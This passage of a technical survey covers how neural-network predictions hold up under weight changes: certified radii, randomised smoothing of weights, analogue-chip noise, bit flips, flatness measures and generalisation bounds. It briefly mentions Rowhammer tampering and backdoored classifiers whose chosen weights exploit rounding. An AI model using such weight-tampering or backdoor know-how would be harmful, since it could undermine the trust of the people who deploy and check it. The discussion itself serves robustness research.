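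A large product Π can still make the guarantee very weak. For ten layers of width 1,000, a margin of 2.55 and inputs of length 1, the guarantee holds for σ up to 0.0004 if every layer has spectral norm 1, but only up to 0.0000008 if every layer has spectral norm 2.

### Leaving room for a corrupted input

Input corruption of size up to ν uses part of the margin before the noise does. If L is the Lipschitz constant for the input, the unperturbed network still has a margin of at least m − √2·L·ν at the corrupted input. That input can also be longer than the original, so B becomes ‖x‖₂ + ν. The condition for both together is

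√2 · L · ν + √2 · e · (‖x‖₂ + ν) · Π · Σ t/‖Wᵢ‖₂ < m.

In the running example, ν = 0.05 reduces the margin by 0.071, to 0.129. The largest σ at q = 1% falls from 0.0050 to 0.0031.

The noise bound holds for all inputs at once, so this guarantee covers an attacker who studies the finished chip before choosing the corruption. A first-order calculation at one corrupted input covers only a corruption fixed before the noise is drawn. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) combines the two perturbations similarly, by replacing the margin with its smallest value over all permitted corruptions and then applying the Gaussian argument.

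### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random noise to give a worst-case guarantee, without needing a Lipschitz constant. The original version, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), runs the network on many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the class predicted most often. In the paper's best-known result, a smoothed ImageNet classifier was provably correct on 49% of images for every corruption shorter than 127/255 (about 0.5).

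The same method works for weights. Let p be the probability that the winning class wins when the weights receive noise of standard deviation σ. If someone then shifts the weights by Δθ, the centre of the noise moves with them, and the winning class keeps a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δθ‖₂/σ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The worst case occurs when the weight settings that produce the winning class fill one side of a flat boundary and the shift is perpendicular to that boundary, toward the other side. Even then, the class's probability stays above one half for any shift shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), which is therefore the certified radius.

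If the margin were linear in the weights and there were only two classes, p would be Φ(m/(σ‖g‖₂)) and the certified radius would be m/‖g‖₂, the same as the worst-case radius. For the ResNet18 figures, σ = 0.0011 gives p = 99.87% and a certified radius of three standard deviations, or 0.0032. A network can therefore tolerate random noise of length 3.5 and still have a certified radius of only 0.0032.

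Chen and colleagues applied smoothing to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, to limit how far fine-tuning could lower its average score on a benchmark. At σ = 0.003 they list a guaranteed region of about 0.01, compared with a noise length of 251. More careful measurement would not close that gap. They estimate p from 100,000 samples at 99% confidence, and even if every sample succeeded, the radius could not exceed 3.9σ, or 0.012. (Their appendix gives the noise level as 0.03 where the main text has 0.003, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.)

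The certificate covers only the majority vote over noisy copies. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) describes smoothing as turning a network into a new classifier, and the guarantee applies to that new classifier. The original network can be far more fragile. Suppose a prediction depends on one weight, trained to the value 1, and the network predicts class 2 only when the weight is between 1.0001 and 1.0003. With σ = 0.1, 99.92% of noisy copies predict class 1, so smoothing certifies a radius of about 0.32. Yet increasing the weight by 0.0002 switches the original network's prediction to class 2.

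An analogue chip is a single noisy copy whose programming errors are drawn once and then stay fixed. This makes p the share of manufactured chips that would get this input right, with no guarantee about any particular chip. Chen and colleagues suggest deploying a single noisy copy, and they bound how far its score can fall below the average. Their bound requires the score to have a finite Lipschitz constant in the weights, which a score that counts right and wrong answers generally lacks because it jumps as the weights change. A weaker bound holds for such a score. If the average is 0.9, at most one copy in five can score 0.5 or less.

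### Accuracy on noisy analogue hardware

Recent measurements use quite different kinds of noise, so the rows of this table are not a ranking:

| Network and task | Noise | Clean score | Noisy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | Gaussian, σ = 0.003 on every weight | 88% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics | 15% of each weight, partly run on analogue chips | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| LLaDA-8B, school mathematics | the same | 70.2% | 62.8% |
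| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | simulated resistive memory, 6-bit converters | 84.5% | 37.4% |
| Phi-4, four language benchmarks | the same | 74.4% | 27.0% |

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) report the two mathematics results in *Beyond Autoregression*. Their main noise model multiplies each weight by 1 + σZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. The length of the noise vector is then about σ times that of the weight vector, so σ = 0.15 is a 15% change. They used 16 chips for the matrix products in the attention and feed-forward layers and did the rest digitally.

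Llama-3 writes its answer from left to right and cannot revise earlier words. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, starts from masked text and fills it in over many rounds. Feng and colleagues credit LLaDA's smaller loss of accuracy to its ability to leave uncertain words until it has more context. Averaging the noise over the rounds does not seem to explain the difference, since drawing fresh noise in every round gave no systematic advantage over keeping one fixed error. Going from 64 to 512 rounds cut LLaDA's relative loss of accuracy from 40.4% to 3.9%, but used nearly eight times the energy.

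The two large models also differ in their training and prompts, so a matched pair with 125 million weights each is a fairer comparison. In that pair, the loss rose by 0.75% in the left-to-right model and 0.19% in the diffusion model.

The last two rows come from *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, and they include rounding in the converters as well as weight errors. The paper also shows that σ depends on both the chip and the network's weights. All the weights in one memory array share a scale set by the largest weight, so a few large weights magnify the conductance errors of all the others.

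Rotating the weight matrix before programming it, and undoing the rotation digitally, spreads out the large weights without changing the exact function or the Frobenius norm. Rotation lowered the ratio of the largest weight to the typical one by a factor of 2.5 in ViT-B/16 and 2.9 in Qwen3-1.7B. Together with centring the inputs, it brought ViT-B/16 back to 82.9% and Phi-4 to 72.2% without retraining.

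The corrections also made the result depend less on the draw of noise. On simulated phase-change memory, an unmodified ResNet-50 scored 61.3% with a standard deviation of 3.1 points over three draws, while the corrected one scored 73.7% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

Retraining with simulated noise is the more common remedy. *ABNAT* (2026) trains a noisy transformer to match the clean one's attention patterns as well as its answers, and reports gains of up to 11.28 percentage points in accuracy under noise.

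### Why bit errors are different

An accidental bit flip occurs at a random location, but like a Rowhammer flip, it can cause an enormous error if it hits the exponent. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 10³⁸. The effect of a single error that large can't be predicted by averaging over millions of small ones.

In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the weights and intermediate values of three networks, repeating each test 100 times. ResNet-50 kept its accuracy at error rates up to one per billion bits, but at one per ten million its accuracy had collapsed in most runs. Llama-3.1-8B had already lost accuracy at one per ten billion, and at one per billion its accuracy fell to chance level in every run.

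They then restricted the flips to one bit position at a time in Llama-3.2-1B. Errors in the sign and mantissa bits had little effect up to a rate of about one in 100,000. When they flipped only the top exponent bit, at about 1.5 flips per run, performance fell nearly to the level of guessing in 10 of the 100 runs.

These figures are weaker evidence about weights than they seem. Llama-3.2-1B has about 1 billion weights, but the test also exposed 156 billion intermediate values, which took more than 99% of the flips. The same error rate can also produce very different numbers of flips in different networks, so it is hard to conclude that language models are inherently more fragile than image classifiers.

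The type of bit flipped also matters in image generation. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) corrupted 1% of the values in the image generator SD3.5-Medium. Similarity to the clean image stayed near 27 decibels with flips in the lowest mantissa bits, but fell below 10 decibels with sign and exponent flips.

### Random, structured and adversarial changes

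The right calculation depends on where the weight change comes from:

| Source of the change | Kind | What suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue programming error | random, one draw per chip | probabilistic guarantee |
| Analogue read noise | random, new at every read | probabilistic guarantee |
| Conductance drift | partly random, partly a shared fading | rescale the output, then treat the rest as noise |
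| Accidental bit flips | random location, extreme sizes | error correction or limits on values |
| Rounding, pruning, low-rank compression | structured, fixed by the weights | run the compressed network, or use a worst-case bound |
| Fine-tuning | structured, fixed by the training data | test the result, or use a worst-case bound |
| Rowhammer, deliberate tampering | adversarial | worst-case bound, if the change is small enough |

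Engineers often treat rounding errors as random, which predicts a much smaller change in the margin than the worst case. If each last-layer weight can change by up to ε, the margin can fall by up to 2ε‖z‖₁ according to the bound of Tsai and colleagues, where z is the output of the last hidden layer. With 500 hidden neurons that each output 1, this is 1,000ε. If the errors had size ε and independent random signs, the change in the margin would have a standard deviation of about 32ε.

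For an ordinary network, the second figure is probably closer to the effect of rounding. Relying on it is unsafe for a network from an untrusted source, because whoever trained the network chose the weights, and the weights determine the signs of the rounding errors. The backdoored classifiers of Evans and Tanner are an example.

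## Stable predictions, flat loss and unseen data

Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly a network's scores fit the correct labels. Much of the research on weight changes therefore focuses on how flat the loss is, in the hope that a flat loss also makes predictions stable, resistant to attack and accurate on new data. These hopes are partly right, but flatness alone doesn't guarantee any of the three properties.

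### Three measures of flatness

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities pⱼ = exp(zⱼ)/Σ exp(zᵢ), and the loss on one input is −ln p_y, where y is the correct class. In the running example, with class 1 correct, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45 and the loss is 0.598.

The most direct measure of flatness is the worst-case loss increase:

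max over ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ + Δθ) − loss(θ).

Finding this maximum is as hard as finding the strongest attack on the weights, so people approximate it with gradient steps or replace the worst case with an average. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) uses two measures based on random noise, one of which averages the loss over Gaussian changes to the weights.

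Curvature is another way to measure flatness. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small change Δθ in the weights raises the loss by about ½·Δθᵀ H Δθ. The largest eigenvalue of H is the curvature in the most sensitive direction, and the trace of H adds up the curvature over all directions.

Relative flatness multiplies the trace by the squared size of the weights. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derive a simple formula for the last layer. If W is its matrix and z the vector entering it, then

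κ = ‖W‖_F² · ‖z‖₂² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

A large κ means a sharp loss, so they call κ relative sharpness. In the running example, κ = 2 · 1 · 0.495 = 0.99.

They focus on the last layer because in a ReLU network the curvature within each earlier layer comes from it, so if the last layer's curvature is zero, the curvature within each earlier layer is zero too. They also state that Hessian-based measures are largest at the last layer, but in their own plots for a WideResNet, relative sharpness is in the tens for the last layer and in the hundreds for earlier ones.

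### When loss and prediction come apart

With two classes, the loss depends only on the margin m of the correct class and equals ln(1 + e^(−m)).

| Margin of the correct class | Prediction | Loss | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | correct | 0.00005 | −0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | correct | 0.31 | −0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0 | tie | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| −10 | wrong | 10.00 | −1.00 | 0.00005 |

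A weight change that lowers the margin from 10 to 1 multiplies the loss by nearly 7,000, but the predicted class stays the same. In the last row, the network predicts the wrong class with high confidence. The curvature there is as low as in the first row, and the prediction is also stable.

The last row is flat only in a limited sense. Its slope is −1, so the loss still rises by one for every unit of margin lost, and the region is steep by a worst-case measure. The Hessian is small only within each layer. For example, suppose a single hidden neuron with input 1, incoming weight a and outgoing weight b feeds the wrong class. Once the network is confidently wrong, the loss is roughly ab. The second derivative is zero in a and zero in b, but the mixed derivative is 1, so the loss can curve when both weights change together.

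A bound on the loss can still guarantee the predicted class. If the loss on an input stays below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half, so the network predicts it. The bound has to hold for each input separately, because in an average over 50,000 training images, a single image can change class while adding only 0.000014 to the loss.

Walter and colleagues define an adversarial example as a corruption that raises the loss by more than a chosen tolerance. They suggest a tolerance above ln k for k classes, because any rise beyond that means the prediction is wrong. But a prediction can also be wrong when the loss stays within the tolerance. With ten classes, ln 10 is about 2.3, yet a network that gives the correct class a probability of 45% and another class 46% is wrong with a loss of only 0.8.

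### Rescaling the weights

Multiplying the first layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the second by 10 changes its Euclidean flatness but not the function it computes. The two factors cancel because σ(ax) = aσ(x) for any positive number a. In the running example, the last layer receives (8, 6) instead of (0.8, 0.6). The trace of its Hessian rises from 0.495 to 49.5, and its Euclidean radius falls from 0.141 to 0.014.

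Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks with identical outputs can have arbitrarily different flatness. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) cites this result as a critical limitation of the flat-minima hypothesis.

Measuring a weight change relative to the size of the weights removes only some versions of the problem. The same rescaling works on a single neuron, by multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10. Adding the same vector to every row of the last matrix also leaves the probabilities and the class unchanged, because it shifts all the logits equally. The table gives the exact radius of the last layer in the running example after each of these changes, with the size of the weight perturbation measured in four ways.

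| Size of the weight change | Original | Whole layer rescaled | Neuron 1 rescaled | (10, 10) added to each row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | 0.141 | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.141 |
| Length divided by ‖W₂‖_F | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Largest fraction by which any weight changes | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.007 |
| The same fraction, of the weights minus their mean row | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

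Only the last measure passes all three tests. The third measure uses the scaling behind adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021. Relative sharpness behaves like the measure in the second row. Rescaling a whole layer leaves it at 0.99, but rescaling neuron 1 raises it to 32 and the row shift raises it to 219.

Muthukumar and Sulam use another norm, which divides the length of the longest row of the weight change by a limit on row length fixed in advance. Rescaling a layer changes a perturbation's size in this norm unless the limits change with it, and rescaling a single neuron can change the size even if the limits do change.

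*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) studies the row shift in detail. The shift was a minor issue in five ordinarily trained ResNets, where the measure started 10% to 12% above its value with the mean row removed, and weight decay then closed the gap. But a common convention, setting one class's row to zero, doubles the measure on average without changing any prediction. The row shift also affects some certificates. In the running example, it raises the spectral norm of W₂ from 1 to 21, so the √2 formula for the first layer certifies 0.007 instead of 0.141, while the row-difference certificate stays at 0.141.

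Dependence on scale is a fault for some uses of a measure but not for others. If a memory chip adds errors of a fixed size to the stored weights, the rescaled network's last layer is ten times more fragile, and the Euclidean radius correctly reflects this. The fraction-based measures would be misleading here because they leave zero weights unchanged. But the original and rescaled networks give the same output for every input, so a measure that differs between them cannot by itself explain accuracy on new data or resistance to corrupted inputs.

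### From flat weights to robust inputs

For a single linear layer, an input change can be converted exactly into a weight change. Corrupting x by δ moves the output by Wδ. The weight change

ΔW = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖₂²

moves the output on the clean input by the same amount, and its Frobenius norm is at most ‖W‖₂‖δ‖₂/‖x‖₂. So if no weight change up to size ε raises the loss noticeably, no corruption up to ε‖x‖₂/‖W‖₂ does either. In the running example, the corruption (−0.1, 0.1) that produces a tie becomes exactly the rank-one change to W₂ that produced a tie earlier.

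Walter and colleagues extend this to deep networks by treating everything before the last matrix W as a feature map. The argument needs four assumptions:

1. The feature map has Lipschitz constant L, so a corruption of size ν moves the features by at most Lν.
2. Every feature vector has length at least r. The corruption then acts like a weight change of at most Lν/r times the size of W.
3. The third derivatives of the loss are bounded, so that curvature controls the loss over a short distance.
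4. The weights are at a minimum, so the gradient term disappears.

With N weights in the last matrix, their theorem is

loss increase ≤ L²ν²κ/(2r²) + L⁶ν³N/(24r³).

A flatter loss (smaller κ) shrinks the first term but not the second, which doesn't depend on κ. Even with κ = 0, the theorem guarantees a loss increase below a tolerance t only for corruptions up to (r/L²)·(24t/N)^(1/3). The paper concludes that flatness gives robustness locally but not globally. The range of corruptions covered by the local guarantee can be very small. A ResNet18 for ten classes has N = 5,120, so with r = 1, L = 10 and t = 0.1 the limit is 0.0008.

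The theorem has two errors, however, and the first concerns the gradient. At the minimum of the average training loss, the average gradient is zero, but the gradients of individual inputs needn't be. Opazo gives an example with three training points, all at x = 1, two labelled class 1 and one labelled class 0. The best network gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, and the three gradients cancel. For a point labelled class 1, a corruption of 0.01 raises the loss by 0.00232, over 210 times the formula's maximum of 0.000011.

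The other error is in the second term. The proof assumes that the direction of the weight change has length 1, but the direction is W itself (up to a rotation), so a factor of ‖W‖_F³ is missing. This can make the bound far too small. If W₂ in the running example is multiplied by 1,000, the logits become (800, 600), and the loss, the gradient and κ are all practically zero, so the first error has no real effect. The corruption (−0.11, 0.11), which has length 0.156, changes the logits to (690, 710) and the loss to 20. With L = 1, N = 4 and r = 0.99, the theorem's bound on the increase is only 0.00065. Restoring the missing factor raises the bound to about 1.8 million, which is correct but too large to be useful.

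Opazo's corrected bound avoids both problems. For a change d in the features,

loss increase ≤ ‖g‖₂‖d‖₂ + D²‖d‖₂²/8,

where g is the gradient of this input's loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between two rows of W. The second term works because the curvature of the loss in any direction is the variance of a quantity that takes one value per class. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and the range is at most D. Row shifts don't affect the bound.

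In the running example, this bound shows that the loss stays below ln 2 for feature changes up to 0.1414, almost exactly the true radius. But the bound becomes far too conservative when the weights are large. Multiplying W₂ by 1,000 leaves the true radius unchanged, yet the bound certifies only 0.0017. The margin certificate m/(√2·L) still gives 0.141, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant grow by the same factor. Bounding the margin directly therefore seems better for guaranteeing that the predicted class stays the same.

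Opazo also tested how much the missing gradient matters, using 2,048 test images and five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. He moved each image's features in the direction of the gradient by a small fraction of their length. For fractions up to 0.003, the loss always rose by more than the curvature term allowed. The corrected bound held throughout, with a median of 1.04 times the actual increase for the smallest changes and 38 times for changes of 1%.

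### Experiments on flatness and attacks

Walter and colleagues trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To control sharpness without retraining, they multiplied the last matrix by a factor s between 0.25 and 50. A large enough s pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which flattens the loss. (For inputs with small margins the loss gets sharper first. In the running example κ is 0.99 at s = 1, 42 at s = 10 and 0.45 at s = 50.)

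They then followed the loss along an attack of 25 small steps. With a large s, the loss stayed almost constant for many steps and then rose sharply. The flat stretch was wider for images whose loss had lower sharpness at the start, although this correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. They take this as confirmation that flatness limits how fast the loss rises nearby.

That conclusion is fair about the loss, but scaling all the logits doesn't change any image's predicted class or true radius. The experiment therefore makes the loss far flatter without making any prediction more robust.

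Another test in the paper shows that scaling can make a network look robust without making it harder to fool. Under a standard 10-step attack with an input budget of 8/255, the ResNet-18's accuracy was 0% at s = 1 and 93% at s = 100. Yet the adversarial images found at s = 1 still fooled the scaled networks every time. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it probably failed at s = 100 because the tiny gradients rounded to zero.

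Adversarial examples also tend to end up in flat regions. As an attack proceeds, sharpness peaks around the point where the class changes, then falls almost to zero while the loss keeps climbing. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) had called these flat regions of confident mistakes "uncanny valleys" in *The Uncanny Valley*. On CIFAR-10, sharpness peaked at about the third of ten attack steps. In three language models, sharpness around the attacked prompts also rose and then fell, but the prompts rarely reached a truly flat region, which the paper attributes to weaker attacks and the discrete nature of text.

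The formula for κ explains the pattern, since Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is small whenever the network is confident, whether or not it is right. The curvature vanishes in these valleys, but cross-entropy measured against the correct label still has a slope close to −1 there, as the earlier table shows. The later paper's claim that gradients nearly vanish in the valleys is therefore wrong for that loss.

Adversarially trained networks, which are trained on attacked images, are a good test of whether sharpness indicates robustness. In the 2025 paper, the flat stretch around each image was roughly 20 times wider in such a network than in an ordinary one, but the measured curvature was slightly higher, at 1.0 against 0.6. The authors attribute this to adversarially trained networks being less confident. Ranking the two networks by curvature would therefore wrongly rate the ordinary one as more robust.

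### Training for a flat loss

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is designed to find flat regions during training. At each step it moves the weights a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, follows a similar procedure on attacked images but limits the change in each layer's weights to a fraction of their norm. Of the common training methods, it is the closest to robust flatness, where both the input and the weights change.

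There is fairly good evidence that these methods help against attacks. Walter and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues with showing that smoothness in both the inputs and the weights can produce networks that are robust and generalise well. They also cite Wei and colleagues (2023), who found that SAM improved robustness without adversarial examples in training. By contrast, an attempt by Tsai and colleagues to train against weight attacks failed, though they sought robustness to changes in the weights, not the input.

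However, Kanai and colleagues (2023) concluded that making the loss smoother in the inputs tends to make it less flat in the weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found that sharpness often reflects training settings more than how well a network generalises. The disagreement may come partly from how flatness is measured, since a loss can be flat on attacked images and sharp on clean ones. The reported improvements are in measured accuracy under attack, and they don't provide a certified radius for any particular image.

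Opazo's 2026 experiments test the link with generalisation more directly by adding a reward for sharpness to the training loss. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell an average of 10.6 percentage points behind ordinary training, then rose by 11.9 points after he removed the reward and changed the optimiser settings as planned. This suggests that the reward interferes with generalisation, but it doesn't show that sharpness is the reason, because the reward also depends on the row shift, which can change measured sharpness without changing the predicted probabilities. To test the effect of the shift, he took pairs of networks with identical probabilities, shifted one so that its measured sharpness was 100 times higher, and gave both the same single update. In all five pairs of fully trained ResNets, at least one predicted probability then differed between the two networks by 0.99 or more. When he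 removed the mean row from the measure, their predictions didn't diverge.

### From training inputs to unseen ones

A certified radius computed for a training image covers only small changes to that image. A new photograph of the same kind of object is usually much further away than that radius, so the training image's certificate doesn't apply to it. Even a certificate for the photograph itself wouldn't show that the predicted class is correct. Theory can, however, bound how often the network will be wrong.

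Muthukumar and Sulam prove such a bound for inputs of length at most 1. Choose a margin threshold γ. For each training image, take the smallest margin of the correct class under any corruption up to ν, and assign a penalty of 0 if it is at least γ, 1 if it is zero or less, and a proportional value in between. With n training images and probability at least 1 − α, the share of unseen images that some corruption up to ν can make the network misclassify is at most

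average penalty + O( √((E + ln(2/α))/n) + (1 + ν)·Π/(γn) ),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Π multiplies together bounds on the reduced spectral norms of the layers, and E measures how many different networks the training could have produced. Input certificates help with the average penalty, because an image that provably keeps a margin of γ under every corruption has a penalty of 0.

The proof places a finite grid over the permitted networks, so that every network is within about 1/n of a grid point. For each grid point, the penalty on n random images is close to its true average, and E is the logarithm of the number of points for which this must hold at once. The trained network is usually not on the grid, so the proof moves it to the nearest point. This is a small weight perturbation, and a local Lipschitz scale for the weights limits its effect on the logits, even on corrupted inputs.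 The proof uses a second set of n images, without labels, to establish which neurons can be expected to stay off for new inputs.

The corruption size ν appears only in the last term. Penalties lie between 0 and 1 however strong the corruption is, so ν doesn't affect the averages over grid points. It enters through the final move, which has size about 1/n, because corrupted inputs can have length up to 1 + ν. Earlier bounds had a term proportional to ν/√n, which is about 235 times larger than ν/n for the 55,000 MNIST training images that Muthukumar and Sulam used.

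But such a fine grid needs an enormous number of points. Each weight adds a dimension, so E grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. The paper's MNIST network has 647,000 weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the middle term is then about

√(647,000/55,000) ≈ 3.4.

A misclassification rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is true of any network and therefore vacuous. Reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 65 million images. The authors acknowledge the problem and attribute it to the proof technique, not to their sensitivity analysis. In their experiments with one hidden layer, the sparse analysis reduced the Lipschitz scale by a larger factor in wider networks for moderate ν, but extra width also adds weights, which makes the middle term worse.

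Other approaches avoid counting weights but have different weaknesses. Muthukumar and Sulam point to a bound by Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) that divides by the smallest distance of any neuron's sum from zero, so a single neuron whose sum is just below zero can make the bound too large to be useful. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) divides most flatness-based bounds into PAC-Bayesian bounds and those that study which minima training can settle in. It finds that both kinds remain sensitive to rescaling and are not tight for arbitrary networks.

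For a network that is already trained, held-out images give a much more useful answer. Muthukumar and Sulam set aside 5,000 MNIST images. If a network is correct and certified at radius ν on 90% of a set that size, and none of those images were used to train or tune it, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the share for new images from the same source is at least 88.2%. The number of weights doesn't affect this bound, because the network was fixed before it was tested on the held-out images.
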